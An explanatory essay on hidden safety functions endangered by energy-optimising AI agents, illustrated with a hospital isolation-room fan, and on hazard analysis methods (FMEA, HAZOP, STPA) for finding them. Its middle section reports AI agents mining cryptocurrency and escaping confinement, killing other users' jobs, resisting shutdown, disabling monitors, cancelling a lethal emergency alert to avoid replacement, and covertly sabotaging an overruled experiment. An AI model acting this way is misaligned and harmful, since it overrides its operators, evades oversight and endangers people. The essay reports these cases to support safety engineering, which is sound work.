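Ventilation is an attractive place to save energy because the power a fan draws varies roughly with the cube of its airflow, a rule known as the fan law. Pushing air through the same ducts twice as fast takes about four times the pressure, and the fan moves twice as much air against that pressure, so it needs about eight times the power. Moving 20 percent less air takes about 0.8³ = 0.512 of the power, a saving of about 49 percent.

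The hospital has to shed 150 kW, and its ventilation draws 300 kW.

| Airflow (percent of normal) | Fan power (kW) | Saved by the latest 10-point cut (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | – |
| 90 | 219 | 81 |
| 80 | 154 | 65 |
| 70 | 103 | 51 |
| 60 | 65 | 38 |
| 50 | 38 | 27 |

Cutting airflow by 20 percent saves 146 kW of the 150 kW target, and cutting it by 20.6 percent meets the target. Saving 150 kW from computing instead would mean cutting more than a third of the computing load. Most people in the building wouldn't notice a fifth less air for one hot afternoon, so an agent that weighs disruption against power has good reason to get the whole saving from the fans.

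The last column of the table shows why the agent includes the isolation room in its cuts. The first cut to any fan saves the most power, so slowing every fan a little saves a given amount of power with the least loss of air. Switching off half the ventilation would save the same 150 kW but lose half the air. To spare the isolation room, the agent would have to slow the other fans only slightly more, by 22.6 percent instead of 20.6, but it has no recorded reason to do so.

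The effect of a cut on the patient's neighbours depends on which fans slow down. Suppose the supply ducts bring 1,000 cubic metres of air an hour into the isolation room and the exhaust removes 1,100, so that 100 leak in from the corridor. If both slow by 20 percent, the supply falls to 800 and the exhaust to 880. The inward leak falls to 80, which still protects the neighbours, but less well. If only the exhaust slows by 20 percent, it removes 880 while the supply still brings in 1,000, and 120 cubic metres of infectious air leak into the corridor every hour.

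A sensible-looking objective can favour the second version. In many buildings, the measure of air quality is the carbon dioxide level in a room, which depends on how much fresh air comes in. An agent penalised for high carbon dioxide would keep the supply up and make its savings by reducing the exhaust.

These savings are somewhat optimistic, because the cube law is only approximate, motors lose efficiency at low speed, and fans that have to hold a fixed duct pressure save less. But if each fan saved less, the agent would need to make deeper cuts to reach 150 kW.

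### How well the premises hold

Few real controllers find the optimal plan. The first premise fits a cooling controller like Google's fairly well, since that system picked the actions with the lowest predicted energy use. It fits a language model less well. If an operator tells one to "get the building down to 1,000 kW with as little disruption as possible", the model doesn't score every plan, and it may choose the first one that works. This weakens the conclusion, but the danger remains because a safety function can fail long before the resource reaches its lower bound. In the example above, slowing the exhaust alone by a little over 9 percent reverses the leak.

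The third and fourth premises fail more often than they might seem to, because resources do several jobs at once. The air that protects the corridor also carries heat away, so a constraint on the room's temperature keeps some air flowing, even though nobody wrote the constraint to prevent infection. This accidental protection may explain why many buildings have run automatic energy-saving software without obvious harm. It lasts only until the agent finds another way to meet the constraint, such as sending less air at a lower temperature. The protection is therefore weakest against agents with the most control and the best search. A simple controller that can only adjust the chilled water will never find that alternative, but an agent that controls every fan and damper might find it in a day.

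The third premise also barely holds for idle equipment such as the spare chiller, which costs almost nothing to keep.

#### Could the agent work out what the fan is for?

A capable language model has been trained on a lot of text about hospitals. If the equipment list includes a fan that runs at the same speed day and night and serves one small room, the model may infer that the room is for isolation and leave the fan alone or ask someone. This is a serious objection to the argument, and it gets stronger as models improve.

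However, the agent needs some clue in the data to guess that a device serves a safety function. The fan's odd running pattern is one, but an alarm relay recorded as 1 kW of general computing gives the agent very little to go on. Even a high success rate can leave people in danger. If a hospital has 20 hidden safety functions and the agent correctly guesses each one 95 percent of the time, it will miss one on average. And even when the agent guesses correctly, it may not act on the guess if doing so makes its task harder.

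The evidence is more encouraging when someone has told the agent what the equipment is for. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put language-model agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat, using a simulator that originated at NASA. Each agent took over a running plant with four crew members and worked up to 24 shifts, four simulated hours apart. It could set the power of the equipment that made oxygen and removed carbon dioxide. In 38 full-length runs without interference, no agent shut any of that equipment down.

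The instructions told the agents to keep the crew alive, so the agents did not have to discover the life-safety function. They were also under no pressure to save power, as an energy agent would be. Even in this easy case, 38 runs without a shutdown are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a shutdown rate of up to about 8 percent. Habdank's result supports telling agents what resources are for, but it can't show that they would work it out for themselves.

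#### Could a cautious objective leave margin alone?

An operator can penalise the agent for departing from normal operation. The agent will then favour small changes and mostly leave alone dormant equipment, such as the fan that clears smoke from a stairwell. This caution probably protects equipment with hidden safety functions better than making the agent cleverer would.

But the penalty discourages the agent from cutting waste as much as from cutting safety margin, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two. This costs the operator money. If the penalty limits the hospital's agent to reducing airflow by 5 percent, the fans use 14 percent less power instead of 49 percent, and an operator who installed the agent to save energy will be tempted to relax the penalty.

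"Normal" can also drift. If the operator retrains the agent every three months, and the software resets "normal" to the past three months each time, four small cuts of 5 percent leave 0.95⁴ = 0.81 of the original airflow after a year. That is nearly the 20 percent cut that the penalty was supposed to prevent. Measuring departures from a fixed, documented baseline avoids this, provided someone updates the baseline when the building changes.

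When the hospital is asked to shed power, it must cut 150 kW somewhere, so the penalty can only influence where. If the penalty grows faster than the size of the change, as such penalties commonly do, the agent incurs a smaller total penalty by slowing every fan slightly, again including the isolation room's, than by slowing a few fans a lot.

### What agents have done

The best-known cases come from computing, where AI developers give agents wide permissions on shared machines. These cases involve processors and servers rather than power or ventilation, and no patient depended on what the agents took. They still give some idea of how agents treat resources that also serve purposes outside the agents' tasks.

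#### A training run that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a language-model coding agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team trained by reinforcement learning. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker.

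The violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own logs and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, actions it had started itself. The agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer, although the training environment was supposed to confine it. It had not been prompted to do either, and its assigned tasks didn't require it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to a wider audience that March.

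The case shows that training can produce an agent that takes a shared resource for a purpose nobody gave it. It gives weaker support to the argument that agents cut margin *because* doing so improves the score. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect, meaning something the agent did as a step towards its goals, but it is hard to see how mining would have helped ROME with programming tasks. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened or how much computing power the agent took. The team responded by adding training examples of safe behaviour in tasks with hidden security traps.

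The team's first warning came from a firewall belonging to a different system, not from the training curves, which track the agent's score. This may be the most useful detail for anyone running a building.

#### Ending one evaluation and stopping them all

A closer parallel involves Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic language model released only to selected partners in April 2026. While Anthropic was testing an earlier version internally, a researcher asked it to end one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model ended every similar evaluation on the server, including those of all the other users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, it had received specific warnings to be careful about this.

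The researcher made an ordinary request to free a resource, and the agent freed far too much. Only the warnings covered other people's work, and stopping everything did achieve what the researcher had asked for. Anthropic is fairly confident that in this and similar incidents the model was trying to complete a user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. But a plain mistake would look much the same, since system administrators also stop more programs than they mean to, and one incident can't settle which this was. Either way, the other users' work was a known function with a warning attached, so the case counts against relying on warnings alone.

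Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, and says the final model is much improved but not entirely free of the tendency. Its automated tests had not revealed how serious the problem was, because long sessions on networked computers are hard to imitate in such tests. The company considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to that date, but also the one that probably poses the greatest risk of this kind, because people give a more capable model harder work, wider access and less supervision. A hospital would probably treat an energy agent the same way after a good first year.

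Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a later incident in which agents solving mathematics problems competed for resources. A fault in the setup sometimes started several of them in the same working directory, where they shared files and a cap on how often they could call an outside service. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrote scripts to remove what they took to be duplicate processes. Anthropic saw this in only one faulty setup, so it is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. But an alarm relay on a shared server is also a process that an agent didn't start and can't identify, so an agent could easily mistake it for a duplicate.

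In October 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent had dropped a safety monitor during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

#### Cancelling an emergency alert

The most alarming figures come from a simulation in Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested language models as email agents at invented companies. In the most extreme scenario, an executive is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert is about to call the emergency services. The model can cancel alerts, an ability meant for drills and false alarms. It is told to cancel only if it is certain that the alarm is false, and warned that cancelling may affect the safety of people in the building.

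The researchers gave the model a motive. It had orders to promote American interests, and the trapped executive was about to replace it with a model with different goals. They ran the scenario 100 times per model and published results for ten models. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 3.6 in 93 percent and Claude Opus 4 in 65 percent. GPT-4.5 did so in 7 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

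Anthropic calls the scenario "extremely contrived". The researchers had closed off the harmless ways for a model to reach its goal, and for the related blackmail scenario they repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. An energy agent would not normally face replacement by the person whose life depends on it. The alert's purpose was also spelled out, so the scenario did not test how a model treats a safety function it hasn't been told about. It did test whether a model will protect a safety function that has been explained to it, and it showed that a strong enough conflict could lead most of those models to act against one despite the explanation.

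To exclude models that had misunderstood the scenario, the researchers dropped any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1 percent of runs when it had no reason to want the executive dead. The study covered 16 models and the chart shows ten, so as many as six may have failed this check. The filter is sensible for research on motives, but for a hospital, a model that cancels a real alarm out of confusion is at least as worrying as one that does it on purpose.

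#### What happened in later tests

*From 8B to Frontier*, a replication posted in 2026, used a version of the same software to run the alert scenario on ten models, again 100 times each. It found that results differed widely by developer.

| Developer | Cancelled the alert in Anthropic's 2025 study (percent) | Cancelled the alert in *From 8B to Frontier* (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 65; Claude Sonnet 4: 22 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0 |
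| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 54; GPT-4.5: 7 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5: 0 to 1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 90 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 86 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 94 | DeepSeek V3.2: 100; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 91 |

Adding an instruction not to jeopardise human safety cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate from 91 percent to between 10 and 13 percent. A written rule can help a lot, but a hospital couldn't accept a one-in-ten chance of losing an alarm, even in an unlikely situation.

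The newest Claude and GPT models may have scored low partly because they recognised a famous test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said in its replies that the scenario was a test. An earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did this so often that Anthropic declined to publish full results for this group of scenarios, according to a passage of its system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the blackmail scenario was real, the model blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being evaluated.

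There is also evidence that the improvement is real. Anthropic reports that it reduced a model's rate of misbehaviour in these scenarios to zero by training it on a small set of ordinary chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. The chats involved no tools and no autonomous action, so the model can't simply have memorised the right answers. Smaller replications also found low rates, but they don't settle whether the improvement is real. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no harmful action in 48 runs of the blackmail and espionage scenarios, but it did not test the alert scenario, and it concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

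In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, some of the original researchers (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for such scenarios. They simulated an AI laboratory in which the agent had objected to an experiment and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for failures and that 20 runs are too few to rank models. Their range for a result like 11 out of 20 would be roughly 34 to 74 percent. Open interference is a mixed sign for an infrastructure agent, because an agent willing to overrule its operator might refuse to slow a fan that it believes is protecting somebody, but it might also override a safety instruction that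 it considers mistaken.

### From servers to fans

Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, thinks the step from computing to other kinds of control is small. Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that an agent keeping a computer service running is already a control system, because its job is to take actions that keep the service healthy. Complex automation handles more situations than simple automation, but people find it harder to predict. Hochstein expects an incident in which agents try to repair a fault, make it worse, and keep trying while engineers struggle to work out what the agents have changed. This is a forecast, but the Mythos Preview case makes it easy to believe.

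A typical cooling controller has far fewer options than these agents had. It can't write a script or open a network connection. Surprising behaviour is therefore much less likely, but the controller can still use up margin by doing what it is supposed to do, such as slowing a fan. A language-model agent connected to both the servers and the building can do that too, and it can also write scripts and open network connections.

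Mistakes in a building are also harder to discover and undo. Anthropic's researchers knew at once that something had stopped, and they could restart their evaluations. The Alibaba team had a firewall that alerted them and logs detailed enough to trace the cause. A hospital's energy records would show that fan 12 slowed down at two in the afternoon, but not which way the air was moving under the isolation room door. To detect that, somebody would have to know to install a pressure sensor in the room.

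## Hazard analysis: finding the dependencies in advance

Hazard analysis is a structured search, before a system operates, for the ways it can cause harm. It helps people learn early what they need to protect against. For example, someone has to know that the direction of airflow matters in an isolation room before they will install a pressure sensor there. The people who design, run and maintain the system follow a fixed procedure together and record each hazard they find, with its causes and a remedy. A fixed procedure is useful mainly because it gets people to discuss dull equipment that nobody would otherwise bring up.

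Three common hazard analysis methods have different starting points. FMEA starts with the equipment, HAZOP with flows such as air or water, and STPA with the harm the team wants to prevent.

### FMEA: what happens if this part fails?

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the system's components and takes them one at a time. For each component it records:

1. what the component does
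2. the ways it can fail (its "failure modes")
3. the likely causes of each failure
4. the effects, on neighbouring equipment and then on the whole system
5. ratings for how severe the effect is, how often the failure happens and how hard it is to detect
6. a remedy.

Multiplying the ratings gives a risk priority number, which helps the team decide what to fix first. Suppose the hospital rates each factor from 1 to 5. For exhaust fan 12, "runs too slowly" is a failure mode and a worn belt is a likely cause. The effect is severe (5), belts seldom wear out between services (2), and hardly anyone would notice without a pressure sensor (4). The risk priority number is 5 × 2 × 4 = 40, out of a possible 125.

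FMEA would probably identify the isolation-room fan, because the fan is on the equipment list and the analysts have to record the effects of each item's failure. The effects they record depend on who takes part. A ventilation engineer working alone might write "less air leaves room" and rate the severity 2, while a nurse would know why the patient is isolated and would probably rate it higher.

The method is weaker at finding hazards that arise when nothing has failed. If the exhaust fan slows by 20 percent and the supply fan doesn't, the combination reverses the leak even though both fans are running as commanded. A team could also study combinations, but 100 machines make 4,950 pairs. Studying components one at a time also repeats the mistake with the two spare chillers, each of which can be spared only while the other stays.

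### HAZOP: what if there is less of this flow?

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry, where liquids and gases flow through pipes. The team divides a drawing of the plant into sections and writes down what each section is supposed to do. It then combines a property, such as flow or temperature, with each guide word on a standard list, and asks whether the resulting deviation could happen and what would follow.

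For the isolation room's exhaust duct, the intention could read: "Remove 1,100 cubic metres of air an hour, 100 more than the supply brings in, and discharge it outdoors."

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The exhaust stops | The supply pushes 1,000 cubic metres an hour out of the room |
| Less | The exhaust falls below 1,000 | Air leaks into the corridor |
| More | The exhaust rises above 1,100 | The inward leak gets stronger, which wastes energy but protects the neighbours |
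| Reverse | Air comes back down a shared duct | Another room's air enters the isolation room |
| Other than | The air goes back into the building instead of outdoors | Infection can spread to other rooms |

The last deviation is something an energy agent might well try, since recirculated air needs less cooling than fresh air on a hot day.

For "less exhaust air", the team first lists causes, such as a worn belt, a clogged filter, a half-closed damper or a lower speed command from the agent. It then works out the consequences. As exhaust airflow falls, the inward leak shrinks, and after a loss of about 9 percent the room is no longer at negative pressure. By the fan law, the fan would then be using about a quarter less power. The team next looks for existing safeguards and finds that nothing measures the pressure difference between the room and the corridor. The remedy is a sensor with an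 alarm, and a rule that the exhaust must always exceed the supply by a minimum amount.

That rule is better than one about the speed of fan 12 because it covers every cause on the list. It also covers "more supply air", a deviation the team would find when it studied the supply duct, which reverses the leak too once the supply exceeds 1,100. An agent that is only forbidden to slow the exhaust could still do harm by speeding up the supply.

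### STPA: when is this command unsafe?

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for systems with a lot of software, where people can get hurt even when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

The team begins by agreeing on losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. The hospital might start with these:

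- Loss 1: A patient, visitor or member of staff dies or becomes seriously ill.
- Hazard 1: Air flows from an occupied isolation room into the corridor.
- Hazard 2: A patient's alarm does not reach a nurse.

Neither hazard's definition includes a fan or a server. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components this early in the analysis, because people then overlook causes that involve other components.

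The team then draws the control structure, a diagram of which person or machine gives commands to which, and what information comes back. In the hospital, the agent sends setpoints to the building management system, which commands the fans. Fan speeds, temperatures and power readings come back. The diagram would reveal a problem, because Hazard 1 concerns the direction of airflow and no reading of it comes back.

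Next, the team works out when each command would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call such a case an unsafe control action and distinguish four types. Here they are for the command "agent reduces fan speed".

| Type | Example that leads to Hazard 1 |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give a command that safety requires | The exhaust fan breaks down, and the agent doesn't slow the supply fan, which keeps pushing air out of the room |
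| The agent gives an unsafe command | The agent slows the exhaust by more than 9 percent while the supply stays at full speed |
| The agent gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent slows both fans but starts with the exhaust, so air leaks out until the supply has slowed too |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The agent slows the exhaust while the room is empty and keeps it slow after a patient arrives |

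Each entry states the circumstances in which a command is unsafe, since a command that was always unsafe would never have been in the design. The table also shows that a blanket rule against slowing fans would be a mistake, because slowing the supply fans is safe when the exhaust has failed.

In the last step, the team explains how each unsafe action could happen. The agent might slow the exhaust because its data classify fan 12 as ordinary ventilation, or because a carbon dioxide target keeps the supply high. The team also considers correct commands that have no effect, such as when a damper has jammed.

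### Finding the alarm relay

The alarm relay is harder to find than the fan because it isn't a machine and doesn't appear on any ventilation drawing.

| Method | Isolation-room fan | Alarm relay |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Likely, if the team follows the effects beyond the ductwork | Only if the component list includes individual programs |
| HAZOP | Very likely, through "less" and "reverse" | Only if the team draws the path of an alarm as a flow |
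| STPA | Likely, if outward airflow is on the list of hazards | Likely, if a lost alarm is on the list of hazards |

STPA suits the relay best. The team can start from "a patient's alarm does not reach a nurse", trace the alarm back from the phone through the network to a server, and then find that the scheduler can pause the program. An FMEA of the hardware would list the server as one of many general-purpose machines and give the effect of "server stops" as "jobs restart elsewhere". HAZOP can work almost as well, because "no message" and "late message" are obvious deviations, but the team must first think to draw the alarm's path.

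STPA has this advantage only if the list of hazards includes a lost alarm. A nurse would list it immediately, but the energy engineers who would normally install an energy agent might not.

### A resource optimiser at Google

In a USENIX article, Google's reliability engineers describe using STPA on software that closely resembles an infrastructure agent. Google gives many internal services a quota of computing resources, and this software, called the "quota rightsizer", reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than it has. The obvious unsafe control action is to cut a quota below what the service needs.

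The engineers had already looked closely at how the rightsizer calculated and delivered new quotas. The STPA drew their attention to the information the rightsizer received. The figure for a service's current use came from several data collectors, combined by complicated logic. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed but give the service too little quota.

In 2021, the rightsizer received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The software held the cut for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it never notified anyone that a cut was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. The engineers point out that the hazard existed for all of those weeks, long enough for someone to remove it if anyone had been looking. Similarly, an isolation room with a slow fan is a hazard even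 when it holds no infectious patient, and the fan can be fixed before one arrives.

The article's safety requirement is that the rightsizer must not reduce a quota below what the service "currently requires". This would not be enough for the alarm relay, which may handle a few messages an hour on a quiet night and hundreds in a major emergency. A rightsizer with perfect measurements could meet the requirement every quiet night and still leave the relay with too little quota in an emergency. A better requirement would state the most the service could ever need, so somebody has to know that figure.

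Google's engineers report that an analysis takes some weeks of an engineer's time, and that they have found hundreds of scenarios before any led to an outage. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites an earlier pilot in which two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. These are Google's judgements of its own work, some made in hindsight, but the engineers' time costs little compared with a major outage.

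### How the methods compare

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared the methods by having participants analyse the same safety-critical software with STPA, FMEA or fault tree analysis. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could combine to cause it. STPA users were on average 12 percent more effective than FMEA users and 21 percent more effective than fault tree users. They also took 22 minutes longer than FMEA users.

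The advantage was smaller at a nuclear power station. In *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Koivisto (2025) analysed the backup cooling for a pool of spent fuel at Loviisa in Finland. The station's existing FMEA covered 27 components with 40 failure modes, and a separate study had identified four operator errors. STPA found all of these and described the operator errors in more detail, but Koivisto concluded that it offered little benefit for the added time. The system has hand-operated valves and no automatic control, so there was little in it for a method designed for software to analyse. The experts Koivisto consulted thought the control diagram was the most useful product because it put information from many documents on one page.

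Koivisto also found that STPA produces a long list of scenarios with no way to rank them, which is a problem when the owner of an existing building can't fix everything. FMEA, by contrast, ranks failures by risk priority number. Whichever method they use, engineers can then do a layer of protection analysis to calculate whether each hazard has enough independent safeguards.

The lists can differ substantially. When two researchers analysed the same collision-avoidance system for cars, the one using FMEA found 21 hazards and the one using STPA found 22. They had 13 hazards in common, while 8 appeared only in the FMEA and 9 only in the STPA. In a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari noted that STPA had found faults in some systems that the traditional methods had missed. The car example suggests that traditional methods find problems STPA misses about as often.

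An overlap like this gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish are in a second. The STPA found 13 of the FMEA's 21 hazards, or 62 percent. If the two analyses were independent, the STPA's 22 hazards should also be about 62 percent of the total, which makes the total about 36. The two analyses together found 30, so about six hazards would still be missing. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are easy for everybody to find and others are hard for everybody, which inflates the overlap.

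For the hospital, having two teams work separately probably matters more than which method each of them uses.

### What an adaptive agent does to the analysis

The FMEA gave fan 12 a likelihood of 2 because belts seldom wear out. If slowing the fan improves an agent's score, the agent may slow it every hot afternoon. That would raise the likelihood to 5 and the risk priority number from 40 to 100, even though the fan and the harm are the same. An FMEA that predates the agent will therefore rank the hospital's hazards in the wrong order, with the easiest ones to cause too low.

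#### Gaps in the team's knowledge

Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, meaning that any way a command can lead to a hazard belongs to one of the types. The team may still have missed some commands or hazards. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that nobody can verify before operation that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm. Some failures come to light only through incidents, often years later, and companies tend to keep their incident records private.

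Hazard analysis works well when the knowledge is scattered among participants, as when a nurse knows about the patient and an engineer knows about the fan, but badly when none of them has it. This seriously limits its use for hidden safety functions, where the problem is missing knowledge. Oncor's engineers could have spent a month on STPA in 2020 and still not have known which meters belonged to gas compressors, though they would at least have had a reason to ask. One alternative is to switch resources off and see what stops working, but that has its own dangers.

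Gaps in the analysis also matter more with an optimising agent than with random equipment failures. Suppose a hospital has 100 safety functions and the analysis finds 95. If equipment fails by chance, about 5 percent of the failures that affect a safety function will affect one the team missed. An agent that may not touch the 95 will look for savings in everything else, including the other five, which may then be in more danger than before the analysis.

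#### Controllers that are hard to describe

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to systems that change their own behaviour. Diemert and Weber object that earlier analyses covered the equipment but not the software that does the adapting, which can also cause a hazard. In their version, the team draws the control structure as usual and then sorts the possible adaptations into four types.

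| Type | What the agent may choose | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes that don't affect a safety function | Dimming the office lights |
| I | Options from a fixed list, each of them safe in all conditions | Three pairs of supply and exhaust speeds that all keep the leak inward |
| II | Options from a fixed list, each of them safe only in certain conditions | A much slower pair of speeds, for when the isolation room is empty |
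| III | Options that nobody has listed or shown to be safe in advance | Any mix of fan speeds and damper positions the agent comes up with |

An adaptive optimiser that is free to choose its own actions belongs to Type III. Nobody can analyse and approve each of its choices before it operates, so something has to assess each one as it arises. The hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the agent to a fixed list of choices, which makes it Type I or II but gives up some savings.

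However, the sorting works only if the team knows which functions are safety functions. A team that had never heard of the isolation room would put "slow exhaust fan 12" under Type 0, along with the office lights, and give it the least scrutiny.

If a language-model agent can write and run its own scripts, even its list of possible commands is open-ended. A control diagram of ROME's training environment would not have shown the connection that ROME opened to an outside computer, because no one intended ROME to have one. An STPA can list an agent's unsafe control actions more completely when the agent's permissions are narrower.

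### Testing a learned controller directly

In a conventional STPA, the team can read the controller's logic to see why it might give an unsafe command. A neural network's behaviour comes from many learned numbers that nobody can read this way. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) replace much of the reading with experiments. They define losses and hazards as usual, divide the controller's task into phases, and disturb each phase to see which unsafe actions occur. They then change the training to correct the problems and repeat the analysis.

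Senczyszyn and colleagues use the example of a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres a second and put the package down within half a metre of the target. They trained its controller by reinforcement learning for 20 million time steps on the complete trip. They then divided the trip into three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and reported results for obstacle avoidance.

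The four types of unsafe control action apply easily to the drone. It can fail to dodge a tree, dodge when there is no tree, dodge too late, or dodge too weakly. The team flew it past a tree in increasingly strong wind to find out when these failures occur.

| Wind (metres a second) | Flights that succeeded (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 2.25 | 100 |
| 4.5 | 95 |
| 9 | 55 |
| 18 | 40 |

At 9 metres a second, most of the failures came from steering too little or too much. A cluster of three trees reduced the success rate to 90 percent even in still air. An ordinary evaluation with one tree in calm conditions would have shown no failures.

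Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in conditions close to those of its training, including wind of up to 4.5 metres a second. That seems generous, because one flight in 20 failed at that wind speed, and even in still air the drone sometimes came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which they define as a hazard. Each of the three cases they describe in detail, including the one in still air, consisted of 20 flights. Even 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent. The result for the strongest wind is less informative about the controller, because that wind is faster than the drone's maximum permitted speed.

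To correct the failures, the team added training stages of 3 million steps each, with increasing wind, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They have not yet published results for the retrained drone, so it is unclear how well the second half of the method works. They also note that people still have to choose the phases, and that they can use the tests to find which conditions go with failure but not why the network acts as it does. Thorough testing takes a lot of computing, the simulation may differ from the real world, and testing can miss rare cases, so the method can't guarantee that it finds every way of causing a loss.

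The simulation is the biggest obstacle to finding hidden safety functions with RL-STPA. Senczyszyn and colleagues simulated trees and wind because they knew both mattered. An energy simulator for a hospital would include fans, temperatures and electricity prices, but probably not infection. An agent could reverse the leak every afternoon for a thousand simulated years, and the test would show only the energy savings. RL-STPA becomes useful once someone has found the isolation room by other means. The hospital can then add the leak to the simulator and test what the agent does on a hot day with a clogged filter and a request to shed 150 kW. It can also rerun the test automatically on every new version of the agent.

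### Repeating the analysis after every change

Chemical plants keep a hazard analysis up to date through a procedure called management of change. Before anyone changes the equipment, materials or working methods, someone has to review how the change affects safety. Replacing a part with an identical one usually needs no review. A retrained agent may give different commands, but it is easy to mistake for an identical part because it has the same name and controls the same fans.

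The team should do a review after any change to an infrastructure agent's model, objective or permissions. It doesn't have to start from scratch each time, because retraining the agent doesn't change physical dependencies such as airflow.

| Change | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|
| The operator retrains the agent | The explanations of how unsafe actions could come about, and any tests of the agent |
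| The agent gets a new objective, such as avoiding peak prices | The same, and the likelihood ratings in the FMEA |
| The agent gets control of the dampers | The control diagram, the unsafe control actions for the dampers, and everything that follows from them |
| The hospital turns a storeroom into an isolation room | Everything for that part of the building |

Claims in a hazard analysis about what the agent is likely to do go out of date sooner than the parts that don't mention the agent, such as the rule that exhaust airflow must exceed supply airflow. This is a good reason to write the remedies as limits on air, temperature or computing capacity, rather than rely on an argument that the agent has no motive to cross them.

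The storeroom change is the most likely to go unnoticed, because nobody changed the software. A procedure that starts only when the agent's supplier releases an update would miss it.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, advise process plant operators to fix the exact version of their language model and log it with every decision, since the supplier of a cloud model may change it without notice. They also recommend keeping a collection of recorded faults and replaying them at every model update. A new model passes if a separate checking program accepts the actions it proposes, even if its wording differs from the old model's. Vyas and colleagues offer this as guidance and report no performance figures. The approach seems sound for familiar kinds of mistakes, but replaying old faults can't reveal what a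 new model would do in a situation outside the collection.

Time is the other difficulty. If a full analysis takes six weeks and the operator retrains the agent every three months, the team will spend 24 weeks of the year on analysis. Most operators would start skipping reviews after a few found nothing. No review can keep up with an agent that adapts within a single task, so the analysis has to cover everything the agent is permitted to do, including actions it seems unlikely to take.

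### Using AI to search for dependencies

Language models could make frequent reviews affordable. In one night, software could read a hospital's drawings, maintenance logs and network records, and find that the nurses' phones keep connecting to a server that the scheduler lists as general computing. People do this tedious work badly. But the published tests mostly cover ordinary hazard analysis, so they are only indirect evidence about finding hidden dependencies.

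Early results were mixed. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT apply STPA to a car's emergency brake and to a system for managing electricity demand, which is close to what the hospital's agent does. They found that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human help but may outperform human experts with careful design. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the STPAs that ChatGPT and Gemini each produced on their own.

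A hazard analysis written by a language model can look much better than it is. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models a piping drawing and compared their HAZOP worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86 percent on a measure of similarity, but only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid. The safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures for people to follow, with few changes to the equipment. Generating a worksheet cost as little as about one cent. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now well behind the best available.

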